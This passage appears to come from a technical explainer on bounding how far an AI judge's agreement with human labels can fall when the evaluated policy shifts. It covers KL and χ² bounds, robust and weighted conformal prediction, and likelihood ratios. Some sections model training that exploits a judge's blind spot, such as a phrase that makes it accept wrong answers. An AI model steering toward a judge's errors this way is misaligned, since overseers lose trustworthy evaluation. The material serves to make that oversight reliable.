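If the weights of π0 are still available, the developer can also run π0 on responses from π1 and measure KL(π1‖π0) directly. The limit from this measurement and the limit obtained through the reference are both valid, so the developer can use the smaller. For the invented court cases, the direct measurement gives a limit of 0.64 and the route through the reference gives 0.44. But two neighbouring checkpoints late in training can each be 6 nats from the reference and almost identical to each other. The direct measurement then gives a limit close to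 zero, while the route through the reference gives no useful limit.

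## Sharper bounds that use the judge's starting error rate

Pinsker's inequality gives the same minimum KL divergence for every ten-point change in a probability, but the true minimum depends on the starting probability. Raising a probability from 50% to 60% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.020 nats, from 10% to 20% requires 0.044, and from 1% to 11% requires 0.169. A judge calibrated to 90% agreement starts near 10% disagreement, so a given KL divergence can lower its agreement by less than Pinsker's inequality allows.

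### Two coin flips

Write p for the rate of disagreement under π0 and q for the rate under π1, with the threshold fixed. (In the first section q was the threshold itself.) For a prediction set, a disagreement is a human label outside the set. The divergence between two coins that land on "disagree" with probabilities q and p is

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

By the data-processing inequality, as in the proof of Pinsker's, it is at most the divergence between the policies:

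kl(q‖p) ≤ ε

Pinsker's inequality then replaces kl(q‖p) with the smaller quantity 2(q−p)², which depends only on the difference between q and p, not on the value of p itself. For this reason, *Rounding via Low Dimensional Embeddings* (2022), a paper in theoretical computer science, keeps kl(q‖p), the divergence between the two coin flips. It uses this divergence to show that an event that is almost certain under one distribution stays almost certain under another when the divergence between the distributions is small.

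As q rises from p to 1, kl(q‖p) climbs from 0 to ln(1/p), so a binary search finds the largest q that the budget permits. For p = 10% the results are:

| ε (nats per response) | Pinsker's limit on q | Coin-flip limit on q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 15.0% | 13.1% |
| 0.01 | 17.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.1 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| 2 | no content | 95.1% |

The coin-flip limit on the error rate reaches 100% at ε = ln(1/p), or 2.3 nats here. The largest KL distance that keeps the loss to five points more than doubles, from 0.005 to 0.0122 nats, but is still very small.

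For small ε the limit is close to p + √(2ε·p(1−p)). Pinsker's limit replaces p(1−p) with its largest possible value, 1/4, so at p = 10% the square root here is 0.6 times as large as Pinsker's. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a similar result for sampling error, where a confidence bound based on the coin-flip divergence is never looser than Hoeffding's standard bound and is much tighter when the observed error rate is small.

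No bound that uses only p and ε can improve on this one. The worst policy multiplies the probability of every response on which the judge disagrees with people by q/p, and the probability of every other response by (1−q)/(1−p). Its KL divergence from π0 is exactly kl(q‖p). The padded answers have this structure, and their disagreement rate of 30% equals the limit at 0.154 nats. RLHF produces the same policy if the reward is higher by a fixed amount on exactly the responses where the judge is wrong.

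Several papers give formulas that avoid the search. *Fano's Inequality for Random Variables* (2017) proves that q is at most p + √(ε / max{ln(1/p), 2}). At p = 10% and ε = 0.1, this bound is 30.8%, slightly below Pinsker's. *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019) proves a version with a variance term, (q−p)² ≤ 2ε·q(1−q), for rates below one half. At the same p, it gives 15.1% for ε = 0.01, near the exact 14.5%, and 30.6% for ε = 0.1. The search takes a few lines of code, so these formulas are mainly useful for rough estimates.

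The gain here comes from bounding a single event, the judge's disagreement, which is known to be rare. Tightening the limit on τ itself would not have the same effect. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) describes a refinement of Pinsker's inequality that helps most when the "balance coefficient" is small, meaning that no event has a probability near one half. But a language model spreads its probability over so many responses that some set of them always has a probability close to one half, so the refinement reduces to Pinsker's inequality.

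### Rare errors can multiply

Suppose the judge has a blind spot, such as a phrase that makes it accept a wrong answer, and one in a thousand of π0's responses triggers it. Then p = 0.1%, and a divergence of 0.014 nats is enough to raise the rate tenfold, to 1%. At 0.1 nats the rate can reach 3.7%, which is 37 times its starting value.

Pinsker's limit at 0.1 nats would be 22.5%, so the coin-flip bound is much tighter. But it is still far too loose for a developer who needs a guarantee that the error rate will stay near one in a thousand. The KL distance needed to raise a rare event's probability from p to a much larger q is roughly q ln(q/p), so the starting rate enters only through the logarithm. Cutting the initial error rate by a factor of ten therefore lowers the limit on the later error rate by much less than a factor of ten.

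### Calibrating for a shift in advance

The developer can also use the bound in reverse, setting a stricter threshold so that agreement is still 90% after the worst shift the budget allows. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) work this out in *Robust Validation* for a family of distances called f-divergences. An f-divergence averages f(π1/π0) over responses from π0, for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives KL divergence.

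They look for the threshold that covers the label with probability at least 1−α under every score distribution within a divergence ρ of the original. This is the worst-case quantile, the highest (1−α)-quantile that any such distribution has. It turns out to be an ordinary quantile of the original scores, taken at a higher level:

1. For a threshold with coverage β on the original data, compute the worst coverage after the shift, g(β). This is the smallest z for which β·f(z/β) + (1−β)·f((1−z)/(1−β)) ≤ ρ. For KL divergence the condition is kl(z‖β) ≤ ρ, the coin-flip bound stated for agreement instead of disagreement.
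2. Find the level β at which g(β) equals 1−α. This is the inverse, g⁻¹(1−α).
3. Use that quantile of the calibration scores as the threshold.

The level depends on f, ρ and α but not on the scores, so the same calculation works for every judge. To prove this, Cauchois and colleagues take any shifted distribution and smooth it, so that its ratio to the original is one constant below the threshold and another above it. Smoothing leaves the coverage unchanged and cannot increase the divergence, so the worst case can always be described by two coin flips, which give the probability of a score below the threshold under the original and shifted distributions.

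Their coverage theorem accounts for having only n labels. If ρ is the shift that the developer planned for and ρ* the shift that occurred, then

coverage ≥ g_ρ*( ⌈n·g_ρ⁻¹(1−α)⌉ / (n+1) )

The fraction in brackets is a lower bound on the threshold's average coverage before the shift. Since g is convex, by Jensen's inequality the worst-case coverage averaged over calibration sets is at least the worst-case coverage computed from the average coverage. When ρ* is no larger than ρ, the result falls short of 1−α by an amount of order 1/n, and raising the level slightly removes the shortfall.

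For the developer's 500 labels, a 90% target and ρ = 0.1 nats, g⁻¹(0.9) is 98.3%. The threshold moves from the 451st smallest score to the 492nd, which guarantees 89.6% after the shift. The corrected version uses the 493rd and guarantees 90%. If the true divergence is 0.2 nats, the 493rd score guarantees 85.5%.

A developer who had only Pinsker's inequality could not do this. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies *Robust Validation* to safe planning, gives the worst coverage under total variation as max(0, β − τ). The required calibration level is then 1−α+τ. At 0.1 nats, Pinsker bounds τ at 0.224, so the required level would be an impossible 112%. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the total-variation case to shifts that also move every score by a small amount. This movement widens the sets without reducing coverage, but the developer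 has to know its size in advance.

The number of labels also limits protection. The threshold cannot be higher than the highest of the 500 scores, so 500 labels can protect a 90% target against at most 0.30 nats. Protecting it against 0.5 nats takes about 3,800 labels. Protecting it against 1 nat takes about 570,000, because the judge's sets would have to miss the human label fewer than two times in a million on the original policy.

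The other drawback is larger sets. Suppose the 451st score is 0.60 and the 493rd is 0.95. The judge used to return both labels only for responses it rated between 40% and 60% likely to be acceptable. It now returns both for those between 5% and 95%, so many of its verdicts become uninformative.

### How the method did on real shifts

Cauchois and colleagues had no log-probabilities from which to compute a divergence, so they estimated ρ. They searched the validation data for large subsets of inputs with poor coverage, raised the threshold until most of those subsets met the coverage target, and used the divergence corresponding to that threshold. They call the right level of robustness the most glaring open question, but for two language models the developer can measure ρ.

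Their first test used nine regression datasets, with 50 random splits of each and a coverage target of 95%. They reweighted the test points along the direction in which the inputs varied most, and standard conformal intervals often missed the target even when the reweighting was mild. They then built intervals to allow for a χ² divergence (defined below) of 0.01. On five datasets where the standard method had fallen short, average coverage rose back above 95%. The actual divergence was larger than planned on all five, between 0.02 and 0.05 on four and 3.65 on the fifth. Those shifts reduced coverage far less than the worst shifts of the same size would.

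They also tested image classifiers on newer test sets, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. The standard method covered 88% on the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% on the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. The robust thresholds gave higher coverage with each of three ways of estimating ρ, and the prediction sets were not much larger. That last result may not carry over to an AI judge with two labels, because a set containing both gives no information, whereas an image classifier's set can include a few extra classes out of hundreds and still be informative.

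### Judges that abstain

The coin-flip argument extends to selective risk. Let the acceptance rate be c and the selective risk r under π0, and c1 and r1 under π1. By the chain rule, the divergence over the three groups (accepted agreements, accepted disagreements and abstentions) splits into two parts:

kl(c1‖c) + c1·kl(r1‖r) ≤ ε

If the developer has measured c1, this gives a limit on r1 directly. Otherwise the limit has to hold for every c1. A lower acceptance rate uses up some of the divergence, but it also concentrates what remains on fewer cases. Maximising over c1 gives

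kl(r1‖r) ≤ −ln( 1 − (1 − e^(−ε))/c )

For the judge in the TL;DR test, with r = 10% and c = 55.7%, the selective risk can rise to 16.1% at ε = 0.01 and to 32.4% at ε = 0.1. Pinsker's inequality combined with the earlier bound r + τ/c gives looser bounds of 22.7% and 50.1%. When both responses come from the policy, ε is the divergence between the distributions of pairs.

Calibrating in advance takes many accepted cases here. For the risk to stay at 10% after a shift of 0.1 nats, it must start at 0.63% or less, even if the acceptance rate stays the same. The exact binomial test with δ = 0.1 needs at least 365 accepted calibration cases to certify that rate, even if the judge disagrees with humans on none of them. A judge that accepts 55.7% of 500 cases has only 279, so the procedure would abstain on everything.

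### The χ² bound and the maximum ratio

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio w = π1(y|x)/π0(y|x), so it gives little weight to responses that became thousands of times more likely. The χ² divergence averages the squared change instead:

χ² = E[(w − 1)²], with responses drawn from π0

To bound the disagreement rate, let m be 1 when the judge disagrees with the human and 0 when it agrees. Then q is the average of w·m under π0, and q − p is the average of (w−1)·m. Since w−1 averages zero, subtracting the constant p from m changes nothing, so q − p = E[(w−1)(m−p)]. The variance of m is p(1−p), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

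|q − p| ≤ √( χ² · p(1−p) )

For the padded answers χ² is 0.444, and the limit is 0.1 + √(0.444 × 0.09) = 30%, again the exact value.

Definitions of χ² differ by a factor of two. Mroueh uses the definition above, as do Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. *Robust Validation* first defines χ² with a factor of ½, then gives the closed form g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1−β)) for the definition without the ½, although the 2 under the root is correct only with it. A developer who puts the halved value, 0.222 for the padded answers, into the formula for the full value would get a limit of 24.1%, below the 30% that actually occurs.

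Neither KL nor χ² always gives the tighter bound. If a small KL divergence ε comes from many tokens that each change a little, the log-ratio is approximately normal and χ² is about e^(2ε) − 1, which is 0.22 at ε = 0.1. The χ² bound then limits a disagreement rate that starts at 0.1% to 1.6%, compared with 3.7% from the coin-flip bound. But if training raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats while χ² is about 100, which makes the χ² bound too loose to be useful.

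The simplest bound is the multiplicative one from the section on total variation. If W is the largest ratio that any response has, then

q ≤ p · W

Of these bounds, only this one limits the new error rate to a fixed multiple of the starting rate. If W is 4, an error rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.4%.

### Comparing the bounds on best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a useful test because every quantity in these bounds is known. When rewards have a continuous distribution, the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n, as before, and Mroueh also gives

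- total-variation distance: n^(−1/(n−1)) · (1 − 1/n)
- χ² divergence: (n−1)²/(2n−1)

A response with a higher reward than a fraction u of π0's responses becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely, so no response becomes more than n times as likely.

Best-of-n can return a response on which the judge disagrees with people only if at least one of the n draws is such a response, so q is at most 1 − (1−p)^n. This is the true worst case, because q reaches the limit if the reward model ranks all of those responses above the others.

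| Limit on q from | n = 4, p = 10% | n = 4, p = 1% | n = 16, p = 10% | n = 16, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 66.4% | 57.4% | no content | 96.8% |
| Exact total variation | 57.2% | 48.2% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| Coin-flip KL | 55.4% | 26.1% | 91.7% | 54.7% |
| χ² | 44.0% | 12.3% | 90.8% | 27.8% |
| Maximum ratio | 40.0% | 4.0% | no content | 16.0% |
| True worst case | 34.4% | 3.9% | 81.5% | 14.9% |

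At p = 1%, the bound from the maximum ratio is almost exact, while the bound from total variation is about twelve times too high at n = 4. The total-variation bound allows all of the moved probability to land on disagreements. That would raise them from 1% to 48%, a ratio of 48, but best-of-4 has no ratio above 4. At n = 16 and p = 10%, the ratio bound exceeds 100% and total variation gives the lowest of the five bounds.

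The differences are larger still when the developer calibrates in advance. If the judge starts at 2.6% disagreement, best-of-4 can raise it to at most 10%, whatever the reward, since 1 − 0.974⁴ is 0.1. The developer can therefore calibrate at 97.4%, which means using the 488th of 500 scores. A developer who knew only that the KL divergence was 0.64 nats would have to calibrate at 99.993%, which takes about 15,000 labels.

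*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the KL formula, which earlier papers often treated as exact, can overstate the movement. If a policy has two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The paper also proves that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. For n = 4 and δ = 1/10,000, that is 0.0024 nats. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long free-form responses but can be far too high for one-word answers.

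The limits n·p and 1 − (1−p)^n hold for any way of choosing among the n draws, because the chosen response must be one of them. They therefore cover the softened version of best-of-n that Aminian and colleagues study, which picks a response at random with a probability that increases with its reward. They do not hold for a model trained to imitate best-of-n outputs, because it can write responses that π0 would almost never produce. For a trained policy, the largest ratio is usually unknown and may be very large unless the developer caps it by design.

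## Likelihood ratios computed from the models' own log-probabilities

A bound that uses only a distance has to allow for the worst policy at that distance. A developer who can run both models knows more than the distance. For each of the 500 labelled responses, the models' log-probabilities show how much more or less likely training has made it:

w(x, y) = exp( Σ_t [ ln π1(y_t | x, y_<t) − ln π0(y_t | x, y_<t) ] )

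To compute this ratio, the developer feeds the stored prompt and response to each model and records the log-probability of each token given the ones before it, which is called teacher forcing. If the log-probabilities of a response add up to −412.3 under π0 and −411.2 under π1, then w is e^1.1, or about 3.0, so training has made the response three times as likely. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) applies the same formula to evaluations with AI judges.

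The prompts and the human labels cancel in the likelihood ratio, as before. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) points out that the distribution of actions under each of an agent's policies is known exactly, even though the world's response to an action is not.

The likelihood ratio is rarely known under covariate shift. A hospital that calibrates a predictor on its own patients and applies it to another hospital's patients would have to estimate the ratio of two unknown densities. Barber and colleagues note that weighting gives correct coverage only if the ratio is known exactly or approximated well. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, call estimating it from text statistically and computationally infeasible. With two language models, the ratio can be computed exactly from their log-probabilities,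 provided that π0 could produce everything that π1 writes.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to use the ratios to restore the full guarantee. Their method replaces the ordinary threshold with a weighted one:

1. Compute w for every calibration response and for the new response.
2. Add up all n+1 ratios.
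3. Go through the calibration scores from the smallest to the largest, keeping a running total of their ratios. The threshold is the first score at which the running total reaches a share 1−α of the full sum.
4. If the running total never reaches that share, return every label.

Here is an example with five labelled responses and a target of 60%.

| Score | Ratio w | Running total |
|---|---|---|
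| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Unweighted calibration uses the fourth score, 0.40, since 0.6 × 6 rounds up to 4. With weights, the threshold depends on the new response:

- If its ratio is 0.5, the full sum is 5.5 and the running total must reach 3.3, so the threshold is 0.40.
- If its ratio is 1, the running total must reach 3.6, so the threshold is 0.70.
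- If its ratio is 4, the running total must reach 5.4, but it stops at 5. No threshold is high enough, and the judge returns both labels.

A judge that rates a response 65% likely to be acceptable therefore returns one label in the first case and both in the others.

The proof adapts the ranking argument behind the ordinary guarantee. If the five calibration points and the new one are listed with the new one last, the probability of the list is the product of all six points' probabilities under P0, times the last point's ratio. The product of the probabilities is the same in every order, so if we know the six points but not which one is new, the chance that a given point is the new one is proportional to its ratio. Without a shift, every ratio is 1 and each chance is one in six. The new point's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite, which can only raise the threshold. An error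 that multiplies every ratio by the same constant has no effect, because the constant cancels.

The method returns every label when the new response's ratio exceeds α/(1−α) times the sum of the calibration ratios. Ratios average 1 under π0, so 500 calibration ratios sum to about 500. For a 90% target (α = 0.1), the cut-off is therefore about 56, or 4.0 nats on the log scale. Since ε is the average log-ratio of new responses, roughly half of them exceed the cut-off when ε is 4. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, simulated a shift with a χ² divergence of about 500, using 500 calibration points, and 38% of the prediction sets contained every possible answer. For a Gaussian shift of that size, ε is 3.1 nats, and about 36% of new responses should exceed the cut-off.

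Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, each with five input variables. They drew test points with a known bias towards some inputs and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. At a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% and the weighted version 90.8%. Coverage varied more from split to split than without a shift. Unweighted calibration on a correspondingly smaller number of points varied almost as much, so the extra variation comes from the smaller effective sample size.

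### Judges that abstain

The exact binomial test in Trust or Escalate counts disagreements on π0's responses, so it bounds the selective risk under π0. For π1, each case should be weighted by its likelihood ratio w, but a weighted total of disagreements does not follow a binomial distribution. Putting the weighted disagreement rate into the binomial formula would therefore give an unproven bound.

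Rejection sampling gives the developer unweighted counts again. If no response has a ratio above W, the developer keeps each labelled response with probability w/W, where w is its ratio. The kept responses are independent draws from π1 and still have their human labels, so the binomial test applies unchanged. In the padded-answer example, W is 3. The developer keeps all 50 padded answers and about 117 of the 450 plain ones. About 30% of the resulting 167 responses are padded, as under π1.

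This leaves only about n/W labels, and W has to cover every response that π0 could produce, not just the 500 in the set. A test can use all the labels instead if it works with the weighted cases directly. Let m be 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and let g be w(m − α) for an accepted case and 0 for an abstention. The selective risk under π1 is at most α exactly when g averages zero or less under π0. The test is a series of bets that g is negative:

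1. Start with a capital of 1 and fix a stake s of at most 1/((1−α)W).
2. For each calibration case, multiply the capital by 1 − s·g.
3. Accept the threshold if the final capital is at least 1/δ.

If the risk were above α, each factor would average less than 1, so by Markov's inequality the capital would reach 1/δ with probability below δ. Statisticians call such a capital an e-value. With α = δ = 0.1 and no shift, an error-free judge passes after 22 accepted cases, the same as in the exact binomial test. With W = 4 and a ratio of 1 on every accepted case, the same judge needs 85.

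If W is unknown, the developer can cap every ratio at some limit B and count the lost probability as disagreements. This probability is the mean of max(0, 1 − B/w) under π1, which can be estimated without labels. Suppose training has moved the policy by 1 nat through many small changes, so that the log-ratio is roughly normal. Setting B = 20 then adds 3.2% of all cases to the disagreements. Rejection sampling keeps about 24 of the 500 labels, and a judge that accepts 55.7% of cases would have 13 accepted ones, too few to certify 90% agreement. The betting test would need about 416 accepted cases, but the judge has only 279.

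Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, measured how much it helps to know the ratios exactly. Their methods either certify that the selective risk is below one limit and the acceptance rate is above another, or refuse. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the method with exact ratios issued a certificate in 583, with no violations. A version that estimated the ratios from samples also had no violations but issued only 8 certificates. The audit found significant violations in 662 settings for a plug-in estimate and in 40 for weighted conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage rather than selective risk.

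They also found that the number of labels needed depends on how much the ratios vary among the accepted cases. In one family of simulated shifts, this variation had a rank correlation of 0.94 with that number, compared with 0.03 for the effective sample size of the whole set. A judge that abstains on the responses that training changed most can therefore need fewer labels than you would expect from the overall shift.

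### Measuring the distance directly

The same ratios give the total-variation distance without Pinsker's inequality. TV distance is the total probability that π1 takes away from responses it has made rarer, so

τ = mean of max(0, 1 − w) over responses from π0

In the padded-answer example, only the plain answers became rarer, with w = 7/9, so τ = 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.2. The mean of max(0, 1 − 1/w) over responses from π1 is also τ, here 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the log-probabilities.

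Each term in the estimate of τ lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate is reliable whatever the ratios are. With 10,000 unlabelled responses, Hoeffding's inequality puts it within 1.4 percentage points of the true τ at 95% confidence. The KL divergence ε is the mean of ln w under π1, and its terms have no upper limit, so a few extreme responses can distort the estimate. Estimating ε from π0's responses, as the mean of w ln w, is even less reliable because most of that mean may come from responses that π0 rarely writes.

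How much the measured τ improves on Pinsker's bound depends on how training changed the policy. If training changed many tokens slightly, τ is about 0.18 at 0.1 nats of KL, compared with Pinsker's 0.22, and about 0.52 at 1 nat, compared with 0.71. A judge with a 90% target then keeps at least 72% coverage at 0.1 nats and 38% at 1 nat. The improvement is much larger when training changed the policy on only a few prompts, because the measured τ already averages over prompts.

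### The price in labels

Weighting preserves the guarantee but makes the calibration set less informative, because a few responses with high ratios dominate the total. The usual measure is the effective sample size

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

Under π0 the mean of w is 1 and the mean of w² is 1 + χ², so for large n the effective sample size is about n/(1 + χ²). The padded answers have χ² = 0.444, so 500 labels give an effective sample size of about 346. Pournaderi proves that the error of weighted calibration is of order √((1+χ²)/n) and that no other way of setting a threshold can improve on this rate for every problem.

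To bring in the KL divergence, rewrite the mean of w² under π0 as the mean of w under π1, since multiplying by w converts one average into the other. By Jensen's inequality,

1 + χ² = mean of w under π1 ≥ exp(mean of ln w under π1) = e^ε

so the effective sample size is at most about n·e^(−ε). Equality requires every response from π1 to have the same ratio, as when π1 is π0 restricted to a smaller set of responses. When training changes many tokens slightly, 1 + χ² is about e^(2ε), and labels lose their value twice as fast on the logarithmic scale.

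| ε (nats per response) | Most that 500 labels can be worth | Worth after many small changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 452 | 409 |
| 0.5 | 303 | 184 |
| 1 | 184 | 68 |
| 2 | 68 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | less than 1 |

The standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets rises from 1.3 points to about 2.2 with 184 effective labels and about 3.6 with 68. To have 500 effective labels after a shift of 5 nats, a developer would need at least 74,000 labels. If the judge compares two responses from the policy, the divergence doubles and the limit on effective labels drops to n·e^(−2ε).

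New labels on π1's responses need no weights. After a shift of 2 nats, 68 new labels are at least as informative as the 500 old ones with weights, so weighting saves money mostly when the shift is below about 1 nat.

The formula can also overstate the effective sample size when applied to a single calibration set. In the earlier example, where one response's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, χ² is about 100, so the effective sample size should be about 5. But the 500 labelled responses almost certainly don't include that response, so their ratios are all 0.99 and the formula gives 500. Weighted conformal prediction still handles this case correctly. That response has a ratio of 10,000, so it gets both labels, and the new model's other responses, which make up 99% of its output, get the usual threshold.

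### Ratios estimated from a few features

Without log-probabilities, the standard way to estimate a likelihood ratio is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, the ratio is proportional to p/(1−p). Tibshirani and colleagues found that this worked well with five input variables, where the estimated ratios gave 91.0% coverage. But one of their classifiers sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which made the ratio infinite, so they had to limit its probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

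For text, researchers first reduce each input to something small:

- *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* argues that matching the full distribution of text fails because of "information overload". Its method, RoWCI, converts each input into a structured state meant to explain the judge's errors and computes ratios for those states. Its coverage was closer to the target than that of the baselines when the evaluated model, the response policy or the topic changed. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses RoWCI during reinforcement learning, where each update moves the policy further from the calibration data.
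- *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) trains a light classifier on text lengths and self-consistency scores. On medical questions with an artificial shift towards harder cases, this moved coverage within groups of responses closer to the target.
- Lin and colleagues compute ratios from embeddings, numerical summaries of a prompt's meaning. To avoid sets that contain every answer, they replace the new prompt's ratio with the largest one in the calibration set.
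- Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *CoFact*, re-estimate the ratio continually as the inputs change. They bound the gap between the actual rate of false claims and the target, and the bound shrinks to zero as rounds and calibration samples accumulate. CoFact outperformed earlier methods on three datasets, one of them built from real users' prompts.

A ratio based on a few features can be better than the exact one because it ignores changes that don't matter. For the policy that only adds a greeting, the exact ratio is useless, but a summary that drops the greeting shows no shift. In Pournaderi's simulation, compressing the inputs to a single number reduced the share of prediction sets containing every possible answer from 37.8% to 8.0%, with coverage at 92.3%.

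The summary can also drop a change that matters. Suppose 20% of π0's answers are long, half of them careful and half padded, and training turns all the careful ones into padded ones. A summary that records only length shows no shift, so every ratio is 1, but coverage falls from 90% to 80%. Pournaderi calls this loss the leakage and proves that coverage is at least 1 − α minus the leakage. When the leakage is small, no threshold computed from the summary alone can avoid most of the loss, however much calibration data there is. With α = 0.1 and a leakage of 2 points, the worst-case error is at least 1.7 points.

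A developer can also use a summary alongside the exact ratio to account for a change in prompts. If the share of prompts asking for legal advice doubles, the developer can double the ratio of every legal response, provided the legal prompts are otherwise the same as before. Counting topics in a sample gives only an estimate of these shares, and *CS-WCP* (2026) constructs prediction sets that allow for that uncertainty.

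### What spoils the exact ratio

The calculation is valid only if the recorded log-probabilities are those of the policies that wrote the text. Landesberg and Narayan tested this by comparing a policy with a clone that used the same model (Llama 3.3 70B) and prompt but a different random seed. Every ratio should have been 1, which would make the effective sample size 100% of the 4,961 responses. The effective sample size was 26.2%, even though they had already removed responses that they could not score reliably. They suspect mismatched tokenization, randomness in the provider's software, or differences between sampling and scoring.

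If the errors in the log-ratio were normally distributed, an effective sample size of 26.2% would correspond to a standard deviation of 1.2 nats per response. The actual ratios had a much heavier tail, so a few badly scored responses may have caused most of the loss. For policies that really differed, the effective sample size was 0.6% after a change of system prompt, 0.7% for a larger model and 0.4% for a deliberately unhelpful one. Smoothing the ratios raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates then ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. A high effective sample size after smoothing is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

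Small errors per token add up over long responses. A bias of 0.001 nats per token changes the ratio of a 500-token response by a factor of 1.6, and this factor does not cancel because responses differ in length. Wrong ratios act as the correct ratios for some other policy, so coverage falls by at most the TV distance between that policy and π1. If the errors are independent and normal, coverage falls by at most 4 points when their standard deviation is 0.1 nats per response, and by at most 45 points when it is 1.2 nats. The developer can avoid some errors by storing the sampled tokens instead of the text and scoring them with the same software that generated them. Scoring π0's responses with two separate copies of π0 repeats the clone test and takes little compute.

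Sampling settings change the policy, so they change the ratio. At a temperature other than 1, the sampler raises each token's probability to a power and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The scaling factor differs at every token, so the developer can't get the correct log-probability by dividing the total by the temperature. Many systems also sample only from the most likely tokens, for example the smallest group that holds 95% of the probability. If π0 had such a cut-off, any response in which π1 uses a token outside π0's group has an infinite ratio and gets both labels. If the chance of such a token is 0.1% at each step, 39% of 500-token responses have an infinite ratio. Labelling responses drawn from π0 without a cut-off avoids the infinite ratios but adds a large shift. If the cut-off keeps 98% of the probability on average, the added shift is at least 0.02 nats per token, or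 10 nats over 500 tokens.

Some models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer that the judge and the raters see. Computing the ratio for the answer alone is infeasible, because it requires summing over every chain of reasoning that could have led to that answer. The developer can validly use the ratio for the reasoning and the answer together, because raters who see only the answer score it the same way whichever policy produced it. But the divergence then includes every change in the reasoning. If training moves the reasoning by 4 nats and the answer given the reasoning by half a nat, the 500 labels have an effective sample size of at most 6, however similar the visible answers are.

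For models that call tools such as a search engine, the sum should include only the tokens the model wrote. The tool's output has the same probability under both policies once the call is fixed, so it cancels, as users' replies do, unless the search index has changed since calibration.

If a supplier doesn't expose log-probabilities, the developer can't compute exact ratios and has to estimate them or collect new labels. Doing neither is risky. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calibrated a filter for false claims on text written by GPT-4 and applied it without weights to the outputs of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of true claims sometimes fell below the target, especially when the target was high. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 responses from each new policy to check whether the old calibration still holds. At a 90% agreement rate,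 200 labels give a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 percentage points.

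## Setting the limit on policy change from calibration data

The bounds so far limit how far agreement can fall for a given change in the policy. Developers often have the opposite problem. They will tolerate, say, 10% disagreement and want to know how far the policy can move. A worst-case bound allows very little movement, because it must hold even if training favours exactly the responses on which the judge is wrong. The human labels show where the judge is wrong, so they can justify a larger move. This creates a difficulty, because the developer then uses the same labels both to choose the policy and to certify it.

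### Why the boldest policy that passes is a biased choice

Suppose the developer saves 20 checkpoints during training, estimates each one's disagreement rate by reweighting the same 500 labels, and ships the most heavily trained checkpoint whose estimate is 10% or less. Each estimate may be unbiased, but this rule tends to select checkpoints whose estimates happen to be too low. With 500 unweighted labels, a policy whose true rate is 12% has about a 9% chance of an estimate of 10% or less. If 20 such policies had independent errors, at least one would pass 86% of the time. That chance is lower for real checkpoints because they share many of their errors, though the extra noise from reweighting raises it.

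Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Prinster and colleagues point out that earlier conformal methods give valid prediction sets for a policy fixed in advance, but lose their guarantee if those sets are used to choose the policy. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) bounds a similar effect for settings chosen from a grid of m values. With n calibration points, the expected loss exceeds its target by at most order √(log m / n), so going from 20 candidates to 200 raises the bound by only a third.

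The developer could certify the chosen checkpoint on fresh labels, but would need a new set of labels for each new choice. Prinster and colleagues instead make the choice part of the calibration.

### Searching from the safe end

Their method builds on conformal risk control, described earlier, which chooses the loosest setting that keeps the average calibration loss at or below α. The average includes one extra case with the maximum loss B to account for the unseen case. The proof requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss.

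Many losses violate this condition. For example, suppose a filter removes the claims in an answer that a model is least sure of. A stricter filter may remove true claims before false ones, which raises the share of false claims among those left. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that for such losses the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

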